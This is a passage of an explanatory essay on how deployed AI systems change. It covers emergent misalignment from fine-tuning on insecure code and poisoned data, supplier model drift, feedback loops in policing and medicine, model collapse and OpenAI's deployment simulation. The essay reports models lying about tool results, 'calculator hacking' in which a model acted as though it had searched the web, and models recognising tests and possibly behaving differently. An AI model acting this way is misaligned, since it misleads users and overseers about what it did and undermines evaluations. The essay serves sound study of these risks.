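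That advice may be wrong for a customer with clean data, since Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety was often worst in the early passes. Neither study supports a general rule about when to stop, so the customer has to test the checkpoint it intends to use.

Real training data would rarely consist entirely of bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests mixtures of bad and harmless examples. After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate was 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to someone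 who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was on a fishing trip.

Training on good examples afterwards did not reliably help. Even after 10,000 of them, models first trained on insecure code could pass the standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled that code. A bank that had accidentally included some bad loan advice in its training data might therefore find nothing wrong until it asked the model about loans.

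Researchers disagree about how distinctive this phenomenon is. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes a model trained on data that expressed only harmless aesthetic preferences. Under the usual scoring rules, 54 of its 918 coherent answers (5.9%) counted as misaligned, a rate comparable to some published results for malicious data. These tests may therefore partly measure general damage from fine-tuning. For this reason, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares each model with one trained on matching harmless data.

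Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the usual explanation that the model adopts a broadly bad persona. They found that misbehaviour was more common the closer a test question was to the training data in the model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. Both this finding and Dubiński's results suggest testing with prompts that resemble the training data, so the practical advice is much the same under either explanation.

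Spotting the problem before training would be cheaper. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to read a sample of training data and predict whether it would make a given model worse in a given way. On a test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%. A method designed for the task, which combined a closer audit of the data with how often each kind of failure had occurred before, scored 69.7%. This method is useful for choosing which datasets to examine first, but it would still misjudge about three cases in ten. The study also measured the outcomes with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match how it behaves in conversation.

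### When the supplier changes the model

A deployer that never fine-tunes a model can have the same problem when its supplier does. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023.

| Test of GPT-4 | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% |
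| Same code, after removing any extra text | 52% | 70% |
| Answers US medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Answers sensitive questions directly | 21% | 5% |
| Answers them after an attempt to bypass its safeguards | 78% | 31% |

The code itself had improved, but the June version put formatting marks around it. These marks look tidy in a chat window, but they stop the code from running if a program doesn't remove them first. A deployer's software could therefore have failed as soon as it switched to the June version.

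The medical results show how an average can hide changes. Accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of the answers changed. Some went from wrong to right, and others may have gone from one wrong answer to another. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of all answers went from right to wrong. A clinic that had checked the March version on particular questions could not assume that the later version would answer them the same way.

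The test on prime numbers was the most disputed. In the first version of the study, every number was prime, and GPT-4's accuracy seemed to fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model could get such results by guessing. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence it had lost an ability.

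Chen and colleagues then revised the study so that half of the numbers were not prime, which produced the figures in the table. The March version still did much better. But the revised test was easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which left out numbers with small factors. More than half of the non-primes in the revised study's range are even, and the March version could recognise an even number when it worked step by step. The June version ignored the instruction to work step by step and only answered yes or no. It did lose something useful, but most likely because it had stopped following an instruction, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's main point.

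The distinction matters for the repair, because a new prompt may bring back an ability that the model still has, but it matters less to people who depend on the product in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point too, and add that such changes can break software that a company has already released. Willison (2023), a software developer who also doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse, asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months. In July 2023, OpenAI acknowledged that performance might get worse on some tasks even though most of its measures had improved, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's reprint of the Scientific American article.

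### Pinned versions, regression tests and retirement

A deployer can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, which means its software calls a specific dated version of the model instead of the current one. Pinning keeps the weights the same, though the supplier may still change filters or other software around them. It also keeps the old version's faults. A company that had stayed with the March version of GPT-4 would have avoided the formatting problem but missed the June version's much better resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards.

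Before moving to a new version, the deployer can run regression tests, which check that a change has not broken anything. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends a "golden set" of 50 to 200 cases with known good answers or properties, small enough to run after every change. The deployer should also record which prompt and model version produced each result. The deployer's own prompt edits need the same checks. In one of Commey's experiments, adding sensible-looking general rules to the prompt cut a small model's score from 26 to 9 out of 30 on a task that involved answering from documents and citing them.

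A small test set is good for catching broken formats and large changes, but it can easily miss a rare danger. If a new version gives a dangerous answer in 1% of cases, a set of 100 independent cases has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a set of 200 has an 87% chance. A pharmacy would therefore do well to fill its set with questions about children's doses and other cases where a mistake could injure someone. It should also compare the two versions answer by answer, because the total score can hide new mistakes, as it did with the medical exam.

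A deployer can pin a model version only for as long as the supplier keeps it available. In 2023, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. When the supplier retires a version, the deployer has to repeat its tests and often rewrite prompts fitted to the old model's behaviour, on the supplier's timetable. A deployer that downloads an open model can keep it indefinitely, but has to run and secure the model itself.

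A proper check takes the most work when it involves people as well as software. Google's researchers needed eight months of visits to learn how their eye-screening system worked in Thai clinics. If a hospital had studied a chatbot as carefully in 2023, the supplier might have withdrawn that version before the study was finished.

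## When does a system's influence on its own data make errors grow?

Retraining on newer data can correct for drift from outside causes. But when the system's own decisions have shaped the data, retraining can make errors grow, because an error can lead to decisions that produce records seeming to confirm it. Training on users' ratings creates this kind of feedback loop. So does predictive policing, where the mathematics is simple enough to work through in full.

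### Patrols and the records they create

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which residents call in, from discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol. Officers discover more incidents in areas they patrol more, and the software may then suggest even more patrols there.

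To study this loop, the researchers imagined one officer who covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate, so the patrols should split evenly. The share of red balls instead settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and on chance in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely, so one area could get 90% of the patrols despite having no more crime than the other.

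Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. With $n_A$ red balls and $n_B$ black balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is black is

$$\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A + 0.11\,n_B}$$

When half the balls are black, this chance is 52.4%, which is also B's fair share of the patrols. It rises to 62.3% when 60% of the balls are black, and to 90.8% when 90% are. On average, the new balls always include a slightly larger share of black than the urn does, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues proved that this share eventually reaches 100%.

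With crime rates this close, the shift toward B could take a very long time. From an even split, and ignoring chance, B's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before B got 90% of the patrols. Over any realistic period, old records and early luck would matter far more than the difference in crime rates. The shift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the software gradually discards old records.

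The team also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California, which Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier study. The two areas with the most records had 609 and 379 past incidents. Based on estimates of drug use, the first area should get 57% of the patrols. When the team updated the urn only with discovered incidents and gradually dropped old records, that area ended up with all the patrols. Giving equal weight to reports from residents helped a great deal. By the team's formula, the first area's share then settles at about 60%.

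Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial product that police in Los Angeles and other US cities were using. Its allocation of patrols varied wildly from one simulated year to another and did not settle at the right split, even when the data included many reports from residents.

The correction they propose is to discard discovered incidents more often in the areas that officers visit more. If officers go to A on 90% of days, the department drops 90% of the incidents they discover there, and 10% of those they discover in B. If the true crime rates are $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$, new records then enter the data at these rates:

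$$A:\; 0.9 \times 0.1 \times \lambda_A \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.1 \times 0.9 \times \lambda_B$$

The patrol frequencies cancel out, so the records reflect the ratio of the crime rates. A department could get the same effect without discarding anything by giving less weight to each discovery in a heavily patrolled area. In the simulations, the correction led the urn to the right split and kept PredPol close to it, though PredPol's results were still noisy.

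Only the starting records came from real policing. The researchers simulated every later patrol and discovery, and they estimated the true crime rates from health surveys. Their results show that a plausible set of rules can produce the loop, but not that it happened in any city. The urn model also leaves out deterrence, which could counteract the loop if patrols prevent crime. The correction assumes that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If it does, the correction might not work.

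### When does retraining settle down?

In the urn model, patrols affect which crimes enter the records, but not how many crimes take place. A prediction can also change the outcome. For example, a bank might charge a borrower more interest because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher payments could make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) develops a general theory of such cases.

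Write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that result from using a model with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ for the penalty for a wrong prediction. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each possible model is tested on the data that it would itself produce:

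$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

These can be different models, as an example adapted from the paper shows. The numbers are invented. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups of borrowers, who would default at rates of 70% and 30% if everyone paid the same interest. The bank charges more interest to the group it predicts is riskier, which affects how many borrowers default. Each percentage point that a prediction is above 50% raises the group's default rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by 0.2 points. If the bank predicts 70% for the riskier group, 74% default. If it retrains and predicts 74%, 74.8% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 75%, and the model is stable.

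But a model that predicted 83% for the riskier group and 17% for the safer one would have a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of 0.188. Its more extreme predictions would push defaults in the riskier group to 77%, making the outcome easier to predict. This model is optimal only in the sense that it minimizes the error, and in this example it is worse for the riskier borrowers.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

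$$\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the weights change, $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the penalty can change, and $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the penalty. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most this ratio. In the bank example, the distance shrinks from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2. The theorem applies to simple models such as linear and logistic regression, with suitable penalties, but generally not to neural networks, because their error does not have a single bowl-shaped minimum.

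Retraining may never settle if a small change in a prediction has a large effect. For example, a navigation app that predicts a clear road could send enough drivers there to jam it. After retraining, the app predicts a jam, so drivers avoid the road and it clears. The predictions can alternate like this forever. Small changes often have large effects where people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating is just below a cutoff are much more likely to graduate than those just above it.

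Farina and Perdomo proved that a developer can still achieve a form of stability in these cases by choosing at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data the mixture produced. This works however strongly the predictions influence people. In the traffic example, the mixture would switch between predictions just above and just below a 50% chance of a jam. That ends the wild swings, but predictions so close to 50% would be little use to a driver choosing a road.

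### Strong influence and the limits of stability

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, offers a simpler way to see what happens when a model's influence is strong. Hardt, who was also one of the authors of *Performative Prediction*, considers a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. Each round of retraining changes the prediction $f_t$ to

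$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1 + d}$$

The term $f^*$ is a signal that does not depend on the model, such as video quality, and $a$ is its strength. The model's influence, $b$, is how much watch time rises for each extra minute predicted. The developer chooses $d$, a penalty on large predictions. The table shows the predictions in minutes when $a$ and $f^*$ are both 1 and the first prediction is 0.

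| Influence and penalty | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=0.5$, $d=0$ | 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| $b=1.2$, $d=0$ | 0 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.64 | 5.37 | grows without limit |
| $b=1.2$, $d=0.5$ | 0 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 1.63 | 1.97 | 3.33 |

In the second row, each extra minute of prediction adds more than a minute of watching, so the predictions keep growing. The penalty in the third row reduces the effective influence from 1.2 to 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and the predictions settle. In general, they settle if $b$ is between $-(1+d)$ and $1+d$, and the final prediction is

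$$f = \frac{a f^*}{1 + d - b}$$

A settled prediction may still be wrong. In the third row the model predicts 3.33 minutes, but people watch for $1 + 1.2 \times 3.33$, or 5 minutes. In the first row the prediction of 2 minutes is correct, but half of that time comes from the promotion, so someone who took the prediction as a measure of quality would overrate the video by a factor of two.

Hardt shows that retraining can still rank videos correctly. If the model has the same influence on every video, its final predictions are proportional to quality, even when its influence is much stronger than the signal. But promotion might work better for some videos than for others. Without a penalty, the prediction for a video with a quality of 1 and an influence of 0.8 settles at 5 minutes, while the prediction for one with a quality of 2 and an influence of 0.5 settles at 4. The worse video then stays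 ahead however many times the model is retrained. Hardt also analyzes varying influence and notes that the final predictions are then no longer simply proportional to the signal.

A developer can estimate the influence from three successive models:

$$b = (1+d)\,\frac{f_{t+2} - f_{t+1}}{f_{t+1} - f_t}$$

The first three predictions in the third row give the correct value, 1.2. In practice, the formula works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If a school holiday gave people more time to watch videos, the formula would wrongly attribute part of the increase in viewing to the model's influence.

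### Accurate predictions that harm patients

The consequences can be much worse when a prediction decides who gets medical treatment. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to spare more dying patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from them, even though they would have benefited most because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. They then die even sooner, which makes the model's predictions look better than before.

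Some invented numbers show how this affects AUROC, which van Amsterdam and colleagues call AUC. Here it measures how often the model ranks a survivor above a patient who dies, with ties counting as half. Suppose there are two groups of 100 patients. When everyone gets treatment, 70 patients survive in the first group and 40 in the second, and the model correctly predicts 70% and 40%. In total, 110 patients survive and 90 die, so

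$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{70 \times 60 + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 \times 30 + 40 \times 60)}{110 \times 90} \approx 0.65$$

Doctors then use the model to withdraw treatment from the second group, and only 20 of those patients survive. Now 90 patients survive and 110 die:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{70 \times 80 + \tfrac{1}{2}(70 \times 30 + 20 \times 80)}{90 \times 110} \approx 0.75$$

The decision has killed 20 people, and a hospital that monitored only AUROC would conclude that its model had improved.

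A calibration check would at first reveal a change, since the model predicted 40% survival in the second group and only 20% survived. If the developer then retrains the model, it will predict 20%, which is correct as long as the patients go untreated. The retrained model is well calibrated and performatively stable, and doctors who follow it continue to withhold the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it cannot have improved treatment decisions. Either the doctors treated patients as they had before, or they changed the treatment only where it made no difference. A model that changes patients' outcomes should therefore become less well calibrated, whether it helps or harms them.

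These proofs cover a simple situation in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and, before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one. The researchers used no patient data, but under fairly ordinary assumptions about how well treatments work, their numerical experiments produced harmful models whose AUROCs rose, in some cases by more than 0.1.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how retraining could entrench the harm. In its hypothetical example, a hospital offers ECMO, a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they do not get ECMO, and they die. Retraining on these deaths lowers the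 prediction to 0%. ECMO might improve enough to save some patients like them, but the hospital would have no records to show it. A bank similarly has no records of whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan, but withholding ECMO can also cause the death that the model predicted.

### Successful warnings that look like false alarms

A model that prevents harm can appear to get worse. Suppose that without treatment, 70 of 100 patients survive in one group and 40 of 100 in another, and the model leads doctors to treat the second group. If survival there rises to 60, the model's AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.55 even though 20 more people survive. A hospital that mistook the decline for a fault might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

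Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. The doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the patient's blood pressure stays up. In a standard evaluation, the warning then counts as a false alarm, so the model seems less accurate as treatment becomes more effective.

Retraining the model on these altered records can do more damage. They show patients with serious warning signs who did well, and without information about the treatment, the new model may learn that the signs are less dangerous than they are. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reported that researchers at the Mount Sinai health system in New York simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions, varying how often doctors acted on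 a model's predictions and how well the treatment worked.

*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, tested a model that predicted deaths, using real hospital admissions but simulating doctors' responses and their effects on patients. After a single round of retraining on the altered outcomes, the model's specificity fell by 9% to 39% with sensitivity held at 90%, so staff would get many more false alarms for the same number of correct ones. When the simulated hospital first used a model for kidney injury and then built a new one to predict deaths, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower. A developer could therefore inherit the problem from another company's product.

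If a hospital sends alerts only when predicted risk is above a cutoff, retraining could make the model alternate between useful and useless. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain sign die without early treatment, 20% die with early treatment, and the cutoff is 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so doctors receive alerts and treat these patients early, and deaths fall to 20%. The retrained model predicts 20% and sends no alerts, so deaths return to 40%. The next model sends alerts again. Each model correctly predicts the death rate under the previous one, but in every second round patients miss a warning that would have helped them.

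One remedy is to predict a patient's outcome under a particular treatment, rather than under whatever treatment doctors happen to give. The model in the last example could then estimate a 40% risk without treatment and a 20% risk with it, and the alerts could continue. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that this requires detailed data, ideally from randomised trials. Sicker patients often get more treatment, so ordinary records can make a good treatment look harmful. Hospitals can also record how often doctors follow a model's advice, which helps to show whether an apparent false alarm was really a success.

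The most direct test is to randomly give some doctors or hospitals access to the model and compare how patients do. In the cancer example, this would reveal the extra deaths that AUROC does not show. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients, treatments or the model may have changed. Without a trial, a hospital can still compare survival before and after it introduces a model, separately for each important group of patients. That comparison is weaker because other things may also have changed, but unlike accuracy alone, it measures what happens to patients.

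### Models that learn from generated text

Language models influence their future training data partly because people publish model-written text on the web, where developers collect text to train new models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) found that repeating this process can cause model collapse. In the early stage, models lose information about rare things. In the late stage, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

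Errors grow mainly because every sample leaves something out. Suppose that one sentence in 1,000 is about a rare drug interaction, and that each generation of a model learns perfectly from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The first sample has a 37% chance of containing no sentence about the interaction. Once that happens, no later generation can recover the information. By the tenth sample, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%. Real models add further errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and their training is imperfect.

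Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They fine-tuned the next model on that text and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a prompt about the architects of medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original text in each round's training data, the models became only slightly worse.

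*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), challenged the assumption that each new dataset replaces the old one, since older text stays on the web when people publish generated text. The researchers trained series of small language models on children's stories. The models' error on the original kind of story rose with every generation when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when generated stories were added to them. Having more data does not alone explain this difference, because models trained on a growing dataset of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

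A simple linear model helps to explain the difference. If generated data replace the old data, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after $n$ generations the total is $n$ times the error of the first. If all the data accumulate, the newest batch is a shrinking share of the total, and the error is at most

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

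times that of the first generation. After ten generations, the error is therefore ten times as large with replacement but no more than about 1.55 times as large with accumulation.

Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Its error still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement, and the faces eventually lost details such as glasses. The language models were also tiny, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not people, had written the "original" stories.

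Hardt's analysis shows why a steady supply of real data helps. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of each new training set is text from the latest model and the remaining $1-\lambda$ is good real text. If training is perfect and data are unlimited, each round multiplies the difference between the model and the real text by $\lambda$. With 10% real text, 35% of the original difference remains after ten rounds and about 1% after 44. Like the quality of a video, the real text is a signal that the model cannot influence.

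Keeping all the old data slows correction when those data contain errors or have gone out of date. If 10% of each new batch is real and nothing is ever discarded, Hardt shows that the difference after $t$ rounds shrinks only in proportion to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving it takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. Accumulation can therefore stop an error from growing while leaving much of it in place. A developer that needs a model to learn a new law or drug dose would do better to give the new text extra weight or remove the old text.

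Researchers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they mean different things by it. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found that even 1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This can happen while the error stays bounded, so the finding does not contradict the result about accumulation.

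Generated text can also be useful. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixtures of web text and generated text. With large amounts of data, models trained on a mixture containing one-third rephrased web pages reached the same error five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Textbook-style material that a model had written from scratch was much less useful, and models trained only on it did notably worse than those trained on web text. The rephrased pages still contained information from human writing, which may explain the difference. The experiment covered only one round of training on generated text, so it doesn't show whether the benefits would last over many rounds.

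Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic collapse is unlikely, because developers keep their old data and choose new data with care. Two of them also worked on the accumulation study, so their conclusion is not independent, but the evidence supports it. They still expect models to lose some rare information, though nobody knows how much or how quickly. This loss matters in unusual settings, where a model may need rare information to answer safely. If training data gradually lost the few pages about an uncommon drug interaction, average error would hardly change, but a pharmacy that asked about that interaction could get a dangerous answer. Developers can look for such losses by testing rare cases separately and comparing the results with those of earlier checkpoints.

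## How well can tests before release predict behaviour in use?

A developer that tests a new checkpoint on difficult cases can find out whether it handles them worse than the last one did, but not how often it will fail in use. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results on prompts taken from real conversations in which the company's models had answered badly. A model that fails on 10% of these prompts might give one bad answer in a thousand real conversations, or one in a million.

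For a release decision, it would be more useful to have a forecast such as "12 unsafe replies in every 100,000", which the developer could check afterwards. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts. (Williams also led the 2024 study of models that learned to single out susceptible users.)

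### Replaying real conversations

The method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and removes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Software searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI fixes grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, and another language model applies them to the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
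5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the result with the forecast.

Let $h$ be a conversation so far, and $m(h)$ the probability that the new model misbehaves in its next reply. Then

$$\text{forecast} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{old}}}[m(h)] \qquad\qquad \text{actual rate} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_{\text{new}}}[m(h)]$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ and $D_{\text{new}}$ are the mixes of conversations that people have with the old and new models. The forecast is right if the two mixes are the same and the simulation reproduces the conditions of real use.

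The team used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about a tool's results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release. After release, it improved the simulation and revised the forecasts, one day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The revised forecasts were therefore blind, but not strictly made in advance.

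### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI has hard prompts for nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13, and the hard prompts did so in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were for extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not show any change. The real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

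In the other 14 comparisons, where the rates changed less, the simulation was right eight times and the hard prompts were right nine times. Small changes matter less, but a developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. Going by the rounded rates in the paper, the simulation forecast 12 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, and ten of these forecasts had the right direction. The forecast sizes were less reliable. For GPT-5.2, the simulation forecast that unsafe replies about self-harm would fall by more than four-fifths, but the real rate fell only from 5.5 to 5.0 per 100,000.

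The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
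| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all 60 forecasts for the three releases, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts can reach a high correlation without predicting how rates will change between releases, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

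The team's own comparison with this simple rule, which assumes that rates will not change, was also disappointing. The simulation came closer to the real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The simple rule forecasts well when rates are stable but can never warn of a change, whereas the simulation can, though it also gives some false warnings.

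OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 7 or 15. All these figures depend on the grader used for both the simulated and the real replies. If the grader misses some kind of harm, that harm is left out of both rates, and the forecast still looks accurate.

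### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a web search. This was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that the team knew of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. The team's automated search found it in simulated GPT-5.1 replies, so the method would have revealed it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one fairly common behaviour, and the method might have missed a rarer one.

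Calculator hacking was also the subject of the worst forecast for GPT-5.4, which was about 21 times too low. To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the mix of conversations are then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference comes from the simulation. Write $r_{\text{own}}$ for the rate in this replay and $r_{\text{old}}$ for the original forecast, which used conversations with GPT-5.2. The total error is then a product:

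$$\frac{\text{actual rate}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\text{actual rate}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor is the error from the simulated environment, and the second is the error from changes in what people talk about. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. The environment must therefore account for at least a factor of eight in the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect this was mainly because the simulation ran the model through different software from the real product, a difference they have since corrected.

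By July 2026, the same kind of check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2, according to OpenAI. But the company had changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened after release. It promised to make such comparisons possible in future. This was a setback for the method, because without the comparison, which is its fifth step, a forecast is only another test score.

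Agents are harder to simulate because their tools change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another language model imitate the tools. In an experiment with coding agents, a judge tried to tell simulated work from real work. A perfect imitation would be mistaken for the real version about 50% of the time. At first the judge made this mistake only 11.6% of the time, but the rate rose to 49.5% when the imitator could consult the original record, a copy of the code, earlier tool results and read-only network services.

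### When a model recognises a test

Realism matters partly because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from real use. It classified 99% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Many of the real conversations it classified this way came from users who were trying out the model or doing homework.

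This shows that GPT-5.2 could recognise a test when asked, but not how often it considered the possibility unprompted. The model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of tests designed to tempt it into scheming.

Newer models more often notice that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% when several models did the original work. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. The reduction was about as large when OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had voiced a suspicion, so recognising the test probably doesn't explain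 most of it. However, a model can suspect a test without saying so in its reasoning.

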